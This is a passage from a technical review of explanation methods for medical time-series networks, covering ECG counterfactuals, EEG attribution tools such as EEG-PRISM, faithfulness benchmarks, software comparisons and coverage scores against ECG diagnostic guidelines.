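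People are tempted to choose the map that matches the textbook, which favors plausible explanations and can hide a faulty network. In the atrial fibrillation example, four methods highlighted the P wave, and their agreement looks like confirmation. If the same number had highlighted the T wave, a cardiologist might well have blamed the methods.

The counterfactuals need the same care. On the overlay for atrial fibrillation, the peaks of uneven height look as important as the fainter P waves and irregular beats. The overlay doesn't mark these peaks as a possible by-product of the generator, so a trainee might take them for a sign of the disease.

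For potassium, the counterfactual showed all three textbook changes, including a longer PR interval that the attribution maps had missed. Jang and Jo count this as an advantage of counterfactuals, though here too the extra change may come from the generator. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the prediction rises from 0.005 to 0.5395 in the text but from 0.33 to 0.60 in the figure caption. Jang and Jo describe the output as a blood level in mEq/L, but a healthy level is roughly 3.5 to 5, so neither pair of numbers can be in those units. They cite research that clinicians prefer familiar ECG formats, but they did not show their own charts to any clinicians.

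### Counterfactuals from other patients' ECGs

Mozolewski and colleagues wanted counterfactual ECGs that a doctor could trace to a real person, unlike generated ones. Their network sorts PTB-XL recordings into the five broad diagnostic classes. To build a library of prototypes, they took the correctly classified recordings with a single diagnosis, grouped them by shape within each class, and stored the most central recording from each group, which gave 27 prototypes.

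To explain why an ECG is classified as normal rather than as an infarction, the software finds the most similar infarction prototype. It stretches or compresses the prototype beat by beat until its R-peaks line up with the patient's. It then copies parts of the prototype into the patient's ECG, starting with the 10% of values with the highest difference scores, and adds more until the network's classification changes. This takes less than a second.

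Copying only parts of the prototype is meant to keep the change sparse enough for a cardiologist to take in at a glance, but the final counterfactuals still change 78% of the signal, or about 9,400 of 12,000 values. Swapping in the whole prototype changes 98%, and copying parts without aligning the R-peaks changes 80%. Alignment therefore reduces the change by less than two percentage points, but lowers the share of counterfactuals that flip the prediction to the intended class from 100% to 81.3%.

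Mozolewski and colleagues report a 43% gain in temporal stability, which they interpret as robustness to small shifts in time. But their formula only compares each counterfactual with a shifted copy of itself and does not involve the network. Flatter signals score better on this measure, and the alignment step can add flat stretches at both ends of the recording.

The choice of which parts to copy has a similar weakness. The software ranks values by how much the two patients' ECGs differ, and doubles the score around the R-peaks. It uses the network only to check whether the prediction has changed. The highlighted regions therefore show where the two ECGs differ most, weighted toward the QRS complex, and some may have no influence on the prediction. The software also deletes any change shorter than ten samples, or about 100 ms at this sampling rate, so it may remove a change confined to the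 P wave.

Counterfactuals succeeded 98.9% of the time when the target class was infarction, 79.8% for conduction disturbance, 68.1% for normal, 65.0% for ST/T change and 13.2% for hypertrophy. Mozolewski and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a shortage of clean examples. This is convincing for hypertrophy, which had 23 usable recordings, but it does not explain why the normal class, with 377, did so much worse than infarction, with 160.

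They also argue that using real recordings guarantees realistic waveforms. This is true of a whole prototype, but the sparse version alternates between two patients' recordings, and the voltage can jump at each join. Schlegel and colleagues raise this objection in the ICFTS paper to an earlier method that exchanges segments. Because alignment preserves the timing of the patient's own beats, the method also cannot show what an irregular rhythm would look like. Mozolewski and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with atrial fibrillation, which Jang and Jo's generator handles.

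Theirs is the only one of these ECG tools that clinicians have assessed. Three practitioners with 3 to more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs reviewed the displays in individual interviews. All of them preferred one counterfactual with highlighted regions to several at once. They were concerned when a counterfactual turned a normal ECG into an infarction by changing chest leads in a way that did not fit any known location of the damage. They also said that some unexpected highlights drew attention to subtle features they might have missed. One suggested matching the detail to the setting, with a single representative beat on a general ward and a brief reason in an emergency department. The interviews covered readability and preference, so they do not show whether the displays would improve diagnosis.

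### Time, channel and frequency in the EEG

A neurologist looking at a suspicious stretch of EEG wants to know when it occurs, which electrodes pick it up and how fast it oscillates. A heatmap over the raw channels shows the timing but not the frequency, and it identifies the electrodes only roughly because neighbouring ones record much of the same activity. *XAI4EEG* (Raab, Theissler and Spiliopoulou, 2023) addresses all three questions for seizure detection. It combines two deep networks with knowledge about frequency bands, lead locations and timing, and shows the contributions of these features in one module. A separate SHAP explainer computes the scores for each network, so each set of scores is valid only for that network. If one network reacts to a slow rhythm and the other to the left temporal leads, the display does not establish that the slow rhythm was in those leads.

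*EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) translates the explanation of a single foundation model, a network trained on thousands of hours of EEG before researchers adapt it to a task. A standard method first scores every time point in every channel. EEG-PRISM then converts those scores into scores for frequencies and, separately, for locations in the brain, without retraining the network. The frequency conversion is exact, but the location conversion is an estimate because 19 electrodes cannot determine the activity of some 5,500 possible sources. The software has to pick one of many patterns that would produce the same scalp voltages, and Shama and colleagues show that any error in this estimate carries over into the explanation.

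EEG-PRISM's first test used 400 simulated EEGs, each with one active source whose frequency band defined its class. EEG-PRISM identified the correct band in 94% to 100% of cases across five networks and four attribution methods. Identifying the band was easy because it was the only difference between the classes. EEG-PRISM placed the source in the correct brain region, out of five, in 60% to 69% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

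On recordings from 124 epilepsy patients, the networks detected seizures with about 88% accuracy, and EEG-PRISM gave the highest scores to the slow delta and theta rhythms. The patients' clinical notes mention theta in 43% of cases and delta in 35%, compared with 12% for the faster alpha rhythm. The highest-scoring region matched the seizure onset recorded in the notes about half the time. A fair baseline is harder to beat than random guessing, because seizures began in the right posterior region in 45 of the 124 patients, and a program that always chose that region would be correct for 36% of them.

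The other half of the cases are hard to interpret. A network trained to detect seizures could do well by recognising how they spread, without looking at where they begin. A mismatch with the clinical notes might come from the network, the estimate of brain activity or the attribution method, and the comparison cannot show which. Shama and colleagues suggest a use in planning epilepsy surgery, where an error rate of one in two would be unacceptable. No neurologist used the display in their study. The display also averages the frequency scores over channels and the location scores over time, so it cannot show which rhythm appeared where at a given moment.

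*The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction* describes a plot of predicted seizure risk drawn over the EEG signal. The developers showed interviewees this plot along with SHAP values and counterfactuals, mostly for false alarms and missed seizures.

Another approach shows the neurologist similar EEGs instead of scores. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoEEG-kNN, which detects epileptiform discharges by comparing a recording with similar ones from its training set. The display shows the matches by the shape of the discharge and by its location on the scalp. The network uses this comparison to reach its answer, so its interpretability is built in. Neurologists are also used to judging whether two traces look alike. Tang and colleagues argue that doctors who cannot follow a model's reasoning cannot use their expertise to catch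 its mistakes. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether similar cases help them do so, and researchers have run one on ProtoPMed-EEG, an interface that also explains by comparison with stored examples.

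## Testing by computer whether explanations reflect the model

EEG-PRISM used a planted-signal test, with simulated recordings in which one frequency band defined each class. In this kind of test, the researcher hides a known pattern in artificial data, trains a network until it classifies the data well, and checks how many of the points highlighted by the explanation fall on the pattern. The other common design, the removal test, uses real recordings and doesn't require knowing the relevant pattern in advance. The researcher deletes the points with the highest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls, because it should fall most when the network loses the points it relied on. Researchers use both designs to measure faithfulness, but they often rank the same explanations differently.

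### Planting the signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested ten explanation methods on two LSTMs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. Each artificial recording had 50 channels and 50 time steps. Seven processes, from plain noise to irregular waves, generated the background. Within a chosen block, the researchers added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Varying the block's size, shape and position produced 70 datasets. The main results cover only models with an accuracy above 95%.

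The methods usually identified the right time steps but not the right channels. When a time step contained the signal, almost all 50 channels at that step received high scores. In an intensive care record, such a map would correctly mark 3 am but highlight temperature, sodium and heart rate along with the lactate value that raised the alarm. The results depended more on the network than on the method. For the LSTM, a common design for hospital records, deleting the highlighted values hurt the model's performance about as much as deleting random ones.

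The same data gave accurate maps when Ismail and colleagues fed them to an ordinary convolutional network as an image, or reshaped them into a single channel. They do not recommend either as a cure, because predictions often get worse, and they leave the mathematical cause of the confusion open. Their correction, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, handles time and channel separately. If R(X) is the map for recording X, the steps are

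time score(t) = Σ |R(X) − R(X with every channel at time t set to zero)|

channel score(i, t) = Σ |R(X) − R(X with channel i at time t set to zero)|

final score(i, t) = time score(t) × channel score(i, t)

where each sum runs over the whole map. The software computes channel scores only for moments whose time score passes a threshold. With the plain gradient and the temporal convolutional network, the combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. That is a clear gain, but many highlighted values were still wrong. The correction is also expensive. A 12-lead ECG with 5,000 samples per lead could need 65,000 extra maps to explain one prediction.

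In the same year, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three kinds of simulated data. In the simplest, random spikes appear in three channels, and the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of those channels, so the correct explanation is that single point. The table also includes the result of a removal test on the same data.

| Method | AUROC for finding the point | Average precision | Fall in the network's AUROC after removal |
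|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.323 |
| Occlusion, values recorded for the same feature | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.344 |
| Occlusion, uniform random values | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.231 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.375 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.941 | 0.520 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

AUROC is nearly useless here, because LIME missed the spike and still scored 0.926. Surprisingly, deleting the inputs highlighted by Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT caused the largest falls in the removal test, although their precision was well below that of FIT and occlusion. Gradient methods marked every spike in the decisive channel, while FIT marked only the first. The network can probably still react to the second spike when only the first is deleted, so a method that also highlights unnecessary spikes does better in this test.

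FIT's lead was larger in the two harder simulations. In one, a hidden state decides which of two channels determines the label, and FIT reached an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.565 for the best competitor. However, the answer key marks a value as important only when the state changes, although the labels depend on the current value of the decisive channel at every step. The key therefore matches FIT's own definition of importance, and a method that highlighted the right channel throughout scored lower even though its answer was defensible.

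### Removing the highest scores

The correct explanations for real patients were unknown, so Tonekaboni and colleagues used removal tests with MIMIC-III. One network predicted death within 48 hours from vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts about the patient. For each explanation method, they replaced the 50 measurements it scored highest for each patient and recomputed the predictions. The network's AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT, 0.095 with occlusion, 0.056 with Integrated Gradients and 0.032 with RETAIN.

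For a second network, which predicted the use of ventilators and of drugs that raise blood pressure, the fall was only 0.050 with FIT, less than with occlusion (0.058), Integrated Gradients (0.068) or GradSHAP (0.072). Both tests included only patients whose predictions changed sharply, which should suit a method designed to explain changes. Even so, FIT led on one task and trailed on the other, so neither result is a good reason to choose it for a different task.

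Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) added further criteria in *Don't Get Me Wrong* and ran 729 experiments with nine methods on non-clinical signals such as engine noise, gestures and pedestrian counts.

| Criterion | What the researchers did | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replaced the highest-scored points with averages | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
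| Sanity | Replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked that the map changed | Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | LRP, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation |
| Robustness | Added slight noise and compared the maps | LRP, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Sensitivity to class | Compared the maps for the most and least likely class | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation |
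| Stability within a class | Compared maps of different recordings, allowing for shifts in time | Guided Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Localisation | Checked whether the map fell inside a labelled stretch of signal | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive signals. No method did well on everything. The sanity result is the most worrying, because the maps from LRP and the two guided methods barely changed when the network's weights were made random, so they cannot be describing what the network learned. Two of these three methods' maps also stayed steady under noise.

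Löffler and colleagues advise readers to check faithfulness and sanity first, but on one dataset a random map had a faithfulness score of 0.57, high enough to make them doubt the scores of the real methods. Faithfulness scores also varied widely with the technique used to prevent overfitting, even among networks whose accuracy on engine noise differed by less than one percentage point. A hospital that retrains its model may therefore need to repeat the tests even if accuracy has not changed.

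### The gap in the signal

The main objection to removal tests is that deletion leaves a kind of signal absent from the network's training data. Ismail and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Hooker and colleagues, warn that accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important information was lost. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adds that the usual metrics do not measure whether the altered input still resembles the training data.

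An ECG has no neutral value that can replace a removed segment. Suppose a network detects atrial fibrillation by the missing P wave, and a faithful map highlights the place where the P wave should be. Setting that segment to zero in a patient with atrial fibrillation changes the prediction very little, so the faithful map fails a test that expects a large change. Setting it to zero in a healthy person's ECG erases the P wave, which creates a sign of the disease and sharply lowers the network's score for "normal". The same explanation method on the same network would look poor for one class and excellent for the other.

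The replacement value can also change which method does better. In the two-input model, S = 0.2 × R + 1.0 × ST, with an R-peak of 1.5 mV and an ST value of 0.1 mV, gradient × input ranks the R-peak first and the plain gradient ranks the ST value first. If the researcher replaces values with zero, deleting the R-peak lowers the score by 0.30 and deleting the ST value lowers it by 0.10, so gradient × input does better. If the researcher instead uses values from a normal beat (1.4 mV and 0 mV), deleting the R-peak lowers the score by only 0.02 and deleting the ST value still lowers it by 0.10, so the plain gradient does better.

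Another measure, infidelity, avoids complete deletion. It treats the attributions φ as a forecast of how the score will change when the researcher subtracts a disturbance I from the input, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (S(x) − S(x − I))]²

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) presents this formula alongside others. If the perturbation I lowers both inputs by 0.1 mV, the score falls by 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.12, while gradient × input predicts 0.04. The gradient does better because the formula treats an attribution as a rate of change per millivolt. Choosing a measure of faithfulness, like choosing an explanation method, means choosing a definition of importance.

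The simplest of the proposed remedies for the gap is to insert plausible values. Tonekaboni and colleagues carried the previous measurement forward. A network trained on hospital records has often seen such repeated values, because software fills empty cells the same way. But a repeated value still carries information. If a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 6 and the test replaces the 6 with 2, the network receives a reassuring record of steady lactate rather than a record with lactate missing.

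A second remedy is to compare two deletions. The degradation score measures the gap between two curves:

DS = (1/m) Σ_i [p_low(i) − p_high(i)]

where p_low(i) is the predicted probability after replacing the i lowest-scored points, and p_high(i) is the same after replacing the i highest-scored points. If the damage came only from the unfamiliar input, the two curves would fall together and DS would be near zero. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used this score to test five methods on two convolutional networks and four datasets, including engine noise. The score differed between classes, and the replacement values that worked best overall often had the largest differences. The best replacement also varied between the two networks on the same data.

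Baer and colleagues suggest that a network learns to associate certain values, such as zero, with one class, as in the atrial fibrillation example. They propose lowering the average score by a penalty for the difference between classes. If a method has a perfect DS of 1 for one class and 0 for the other, its average is 0.5, and the penalty reduces it to 0. This penalty exposes the imbalance but does not show whether the explanation or the test caused it. When a disease is rare, most test recordings are healthy, so an ordinary average could hide failure on patients with the disease.

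The more thorough remedy, proposed by Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the highlighted points from the training data as well and train a network again, so that gaps are no longer strange to it. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a new network learns to classify from only the 20% of time steps with the highest scores. However, the new network's accuracy shows that those steps contain information about the class, not that the original network used them. The position of the gaps can also reveal the class. If a method always keeps the start of the recording for one class and the end for the other, the new network can identify the class from the gaps alone, much as Lee and Chang's masked images contained the correct label.

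Baer and colleagues also describe work by Turbé and colleagues (2023), who included altered signals in the original training. This removes the mismatch without a second network, but the results apply only to a network trained that way. A hospital could learn about its own system from the test only if it used that network on its patients.

### When the two tests contradict each other

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran both designs on the same signals. Their benchmark is the most informative of the recent ones, partly because they were not promoting an explanation method of their own. They hid one of four shapes (a raised level, a bump, a wave or a ramp) at a random place in 150 points of noise. The two classes differed only in either the height or the length of the shape, which made eight datasets.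 They explained two convolutional networks with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

The explanations matched the planted signal better for the class with the taller or longer shape in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. For example, when one network had to distinguish tall waves from low ones, occlusion found the tall waves much better, scoring 0.681 against 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its degradation score, with zeros as the replacement, was 0.231 for tall waves and 0.561 for low ones. Across individual recordings, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good degradation score gave almost no indication of whether the explanation had found the signal.

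The planted-signal test may be wrong in some of these cases. It treats the whole shape as the correct answer, but a network needs only enough of the shape to tell the classes apart. For a raised level, the methods seemed to focus on the points where the level changed, and both tests gave low scores. Similarly, a cardiologist measures a PR interval from its two ends, not the samples in between. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their signals had only one channel and one pattern each, making them much simpler than a real ECG.

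Ismail and colleagues had already found in 2020 that, in most of their cases, the methods whose deletions reduced the network's performance fastest had the lowest precision and recall. When a study of an ECG network offers a removal test as its only evidence of faithfulness, readers can conclude that the output changes when particular values replace the points marked as important, but not that the network found the disease there.

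### What the benchmarks of 2026 add

Researchers used to build their own artificial data for each study. Baer's (2026) package *xaitimesynth* generates background signals with planted patterns, records where each pattern lies, and computes the standard scores. This makes it easier to repeat a test on a new network, although the signals are still simple sums of a background and a pattern.

The planted signals have also become harder to find because competing ones surround them. This makes the test more realistic but its answer key less certain. *AnchorMoE* uses four datasets with different distractions. In one, a weak offset in the last channel differs between the classes, but the answer key treats it as context and leaves it unmarked. A network could learn from that offset, and a faithful explanation would then lose points for highlighting it.

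Tests of explanations now exist for forecasting models too. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses 96 past values in each of four channels to forecast the next 24, and each channel has an even chance of containing a planted signal that drives the future values. The researchers used planted signals as a check because the result of any removal test on real data depends on how they choose to remove inputs. *WinTSR* (2024) extends Temporal Saliency Rescaling to time windows, and its software covers more than 20 recent models, including three foundation models. According to its introduction, earlier benchmarks relied too much on simple networks and classification.

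*NVExplain* (2026) applies a removal test to forecasts. The researchers replace the values at the highest-scoring past time steps with each channel's average and measure how much the forecast changes relative to its size. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed.

| Method | Transformer temperature | Exchange rates | Influenza-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
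| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for sequences | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain, best version | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

Attention weights did slightly worse than a random choice on two of the four datasets, which adds to the doubts about using them as explanations. On influenza, the only health dataset of the four, Integrated Gradients did better than the new method. Pass rates near 99% are not conclusive, because replacing recent values with a long-run average can create a jump that was absent from the forecasting models' training data.

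Two other studies test conditions that matter in hospitals. *TimeSAE* (2026) checks whether explanations stay faithful when the data come from a different source, such as another group of athletes. Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a network trained elsewhere. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) examines a classifier designed to be interpretable by working through a set of concepts. In deletion tests on epilepsy and activity data, two explainers that learn masks, TimeX and TimeX++, did no better than random. A post-hoc method can therefore be of little use on a network that is already interpretable. This evidence is limited because it comes from deletion tests run by the developers of the competing approach.

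That conflict of interest is common. In most of these benchmarks, the developers of a new method test it on signals they chose and find that it performs best on most measures. In independent comparisons, such as those by Löffler and colleagues and Baer and colleagues, no method has consistently performed best.

### Small changes in the signal

A slight movement of an electrode should not send the highlights from the P wave to the T wave if the diagnosis stays the same. Löffler and colleagues measured this by adding many small disturbances, up to a chosen size a, and recording the largest change in the map M:

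instability(x) = max ‖M(x̂) − M(x)‖, over all x̂ within distance a of x

The search is slow. For one network and dataset, it reached the time limit of 12 days.

SmoothGrad was among the less robust methods, even though it averages maps over noisy copies of the input to make the result more stable. LRP was among the more robust but failed the sanity check. A map that always highlighted the tallest peak would be robust without explaining any network. Some instability is also legitimate, because if slight noise changes a network's output, the explanation should change too. Stability is therefore useful mainly for rejecting a method that has already passed a test of faithfulness.

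Chung and colleagues found that explaining models in terms of time and frequency, instead of time alone, made the explanations more consistent but hardly changed how faithfully they reflected the model. Across nine datasets and three classifiers, the robustness score for the top eight features rose from 0.58 to 0.69 for LIME and from 0.59 to 0.70 for KernelSHAP. Faithfulness went from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and from 0.131 to 0.128 for KernelSHAP, and both changes were well within the variation between classifiers.

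### Causal and associational attributions

Most removal methods ask how the output changes when a typical segment replaces the patient's own. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, argue that this gives only an association, and that the more useful question is how the output would change if the segment came from a healthy person. They trained generative models to fill in missing segments of a signal, so that no visible gap remains. For segment c, the two attributions are

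associational = log₂ f(x) − log₂ average f(x with c refilled from all recordings)

causal = log₂ average f(x with c refilled as diseased) − log₂ average f(x with c refilled as healthy)

where f is the predicted probability of the disease, and each average covers 40 refills. The rest of the patient's signal guides the refill in both cases.

Suppose the network gives a patient an 80% probability of infarction. Refilling the T wave from all recordings might raise this to 90%, because the rest of the beat looks like an infarction and the generator therefore adds a more typical T wave. The associational score is then log₂(0.8/0.9) = −0.17, as though the T wave were evidence against the disease. If healthy refills lower the probability to 50% and diseased refills leave it at 80% on average, the causal score is log₂(0.8/0.5) = +0.68. Both calculations are correct, but they use different references,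 like Integrated Gradients with different baselines.

Sign reversals of this kind occurred in real data. On PTB-XL, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff studied a network that separates infarction of the heart's lower wall from normal ECGs with an AUROC of 0.972. The associational and causal scores were both positive for the QRS complex in leads II, III and aVF, as cardiologists would expect. For the T wave and the P wave in lead III, the associational score was negative and the causal score positive. On EEGs from patients with schizophrenia and healthy people, the associational scores formed no clear pattern across channels.

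Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff prefer the causal scores because these scores agree better with the medical literature. This agreement is evidence that the scores are plausible, but not that they reflect the network, which could have learned something that contradicts the literature. "Causal" here refers to the effect of a disease-like segment on the network's output, under an assumed model of how the disease shapes the signal, not to the cause of the patient's illness.

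The method also keeps each segment at its original length. It therefore cannot represent left bundle branch block properly, because a healthy refill would still be as wide as the abnormal QRS complex. Joining segments smoothly reduces the problem of unfamiliar input but does not remove it, because a healthy T wave attached to an infarcted beat may never occur in a patient.

### The available software

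Peter and colleagues searched GitHub for software that explains time-series classifiers or evaluates the explanations. Of 589 projects, six met their criteria.

| Software | Explanation methods | Evaluation metrics | Metrics made for time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 26 | 36 | 0 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 17 | 2 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
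| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the tools offer 52 different metrics, many of them shared. Of these, 27 are removal tests or other perturbation tests, and 15 compare a map with a known answer. Only two, Mask Information and Mask Entropy, were made for time series, and both need a known answer. All the datasets with known answers are artificial. The software time_interpret includes MIMIC-III, but nobody knows the correct explanations for its patients. No metric evaluates explanations in terms of frequency, so EEG tools have no standard test.

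In the review, one explanation method gave very different results in two software packages. Peter and colleagues trained a network to separate right bundle branch block from healthy ECGs, with 97% accuracy, and applied Integrated Gradients through TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, using a flat-line baseline and 50 steps in both. Across 443 test ECGs, the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5. Four other methods gave identical results in both packages.

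Only the SIGN-XAI-2 version highlighted the M-shaped pattern in lead V1 that cardiologists look for. This does not prove that version correct, because a faulty calculation can also highlight a familiar pattern, and two of the reviewers, Gumpfer and Hannig, helped develop the package. The completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would be a better way to find the error. Until developers resolve it, a study that reports only "Integrated Gradients" does not fully specify its method.

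### Scores without a reader

An explanation could score perfectly on all these tests and still not benefit anyone. A map can identify exactly which samples of lead V4 produced a false alarm, and the doctor may still order the treatment, perhaps with more confidence because the alarm now comes with a reason. A less faithful map might prevent the mistake if it prompts the doctor to measure the ST segment again. Chung and colleagues also studied how users perceived their explanations, but favourable opinions don't show that diagnoses improved.

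## Checking ECG explanations against diagnostic guidelines

Planted signals provide a known answer to check an explanation against, but they are not real heartbeats. Patient recordings lack such an answer, though for the ECG, cardiologists can supply much of it because diagnostic guidelines name the part of the beat that defines each disorder. The American heart societies publish these criteria in a series. Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, cover conduction faults inside the ventricles, and part IV of the series (2009) covers the ST segment, the T and U waves and the QT interval.

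Gumpfer and colleagues turned such criteria into a test. For each of four disorders, two board-certified cardiologists marked the part of a standard 500-time-step beat where a doctor would look for that disorder.

| Disorder | Main criterion | Reference region | Share of a random map inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | PR interval longer than 200 ms | Start of P wave to start of QRS | 34.0% |
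| Ischaemia | ST segment raised or lowered in related leads | End of QRS to start of T wave | 38.1% |
| Right bundle branch block | Wide QRS, M-shaped in V1–V2 | QRS complex | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | Wide QRS, deep S wave in V1–V2, broad notched R wave in V5–V6 | QRS complex | 31.9% |

A method that always highlights tall waves should do well on the bundle branch blocks, whose diagnostic region is the QRS complex, and badly on the other two.

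### From reference regions to a score

Gumpfer and colleagues trained one convolutional network per disorder on PTB-XL. The networks reached AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 on held-out recordings. The researchers then used 13 gradient-based methods to explain the predictions for test recordings in which each network had correctly found its disorder. From each of these recordings they cut two beats, stretched them to the standard length and kept only the positive attributions, which supported the diagnosis. They scaled these to between 0 and 1 and dropped values below 0.05 as noise.

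Coverage is the percentage of all remaining attribution that falls inside the reference region:

Cov = 100 × Σ M(t) · R⁺(b, l, t) / Σ R⁺(b, l, t)

R⁺ is the positive attribution at beat b, lead l and time step t, M(t) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and both sums run over all beats, leads and time steps. The regions differ in width, so the same coverage can be good for one disorder and poor for another. Normalised coverage corrects for this with the result of a random map:

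NCov = 100 × (Cov − Cov_random) / (100 − Cov_random)

A random map scores 0%, a map entirely inside the region scores 100%, and a negative score means that the method avoided the region. The worst case is the lowest of the four values:

NCov_min = min(NCov for each of the four disorders)

Gumpfer and colleagues prefer the worst case to the average because a hospital would choose one explanation method and use it for patients with different disorders.

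### What the 13 methods highlighted

The table's first column of numbers gives the average rank correlation between attribution size and signal height. The other columns give normalised coverage in percent.

| Method | Correlation with height | Ischaemia | AV block | Left block | Right block | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (ε-rule) with SIGN | 0.16 | 41.5 | 56.7 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 41.5 |
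| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 22.9 | 37.7 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 22.9 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 22.8 | 47.7 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 45.4 | 22.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 15.5 | 34.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 53.6 | 15.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | −2.9 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 12.3 | 17.1 | −2.9 |
| GradSHAP | 0.33 | −5.5 | 32.6 | 75.8 | 80.9 | 45.9 | −5.5 |
| LRP (αβ-rule) | 0.43 | −6.9 | 60.8 | 93.3 | 44.5 | 47.9 | −6.9 |
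| Gradient | 0.07 | −8.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 36.3 | −8.6 |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 0.9 | 65.8 | 6.0 | −11.2 | 15.4 | −11.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −14.6 | −9.0 | 71.5 | 94.4 | 35.6 | −14.6 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 0.65 | −33.4 | −7.6 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 30.6 | −33.4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | −37.7 | 36.9 | 90.6 | 86.9 | 44.2 | −37.7 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0.67 | −54.0 | 24.9 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 39.4 | −54.0 |

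Integrated Gradients attributions correlated most strongly with the height of the signal, at 0.69. Gumpfer and colleagues concede that such correlations are partly arithmetic, since these methods multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. The location of the attributions is better evidence. For ischaemia, LRP with the ε-rule put 4.6% of its relevance in the ST region, compared with 38.1% for a random map. Its normalised score was −54.0%, close to the minimum of −61.6% for a map that avoided the region completely. The SIGN variant of LRP, applied to the same network and recordings, put 63.8% of its relevance in the ST region.

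Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one disorder, but their averages do not show this. LRP with the ε-rule scores above 90% on both bundle branch blocks, which lifts its mean to 39.4%, ten points higher than that of SmoothGrad × SIGN. Someone choosing by the average would pick LRP over SmoothGrad × SIGN, which never fell below 22.9%, and would then show patients with suspected ischaemia a map that draws attention away from the ST segment.

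The high scores on the bundle branch blocks are also easy to get. Gumpfer and colleagues scored the ECG trace itself as if it were an explanation, and it got 42.3% for right bundle branch block with no network involved.

A method can also fail without following the signal's height. The plain gradient had a correlation of just 0.07 with the height and still fell below chance on ischaemia, whereas gradient × SIGN reached 22.8%. This is probably partly because of ST depression, where the plain gradient is negative even though the segment is evidence for the disease, and the test discards negative scores.

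### What a high coverage leaves open

Coverage measures whether the relevance lies in the right part of the beat, but not whether it marks the right feature. For the bundle branch blocks, the methods that follow amplitude concentrated relevance on the R-peak, while the diagnosis depends on the width and shape of the whole QRS complex. A map that marks only the R-peak still gets a full coverage score because the region covers the entire QRS. The regions also do not distinguish between leads, so a map's score would not drop if all its evidence for left bundle branch block were in a lead that no cardiologist would consult.

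Twelve of the 13 methods did worst on ischaemia, so ranking methods by their worst case in practice ranks them on one disorder, one network and one reference region. Gumpfer and colleagues tested how much the region boundaries matter. Moving them by 10 time steps, about 20 ms in a one-second beat, did not change the order of the groups. Widening the regions by 20 steps on each side raised several of the failing methods above chance, because the ST region then included part of the QRS complex. LRP with SIGN stayed first throughout. The regions were already generous, since an ST segment of 100 to 120 ms takes up much less than 38% of a beat.

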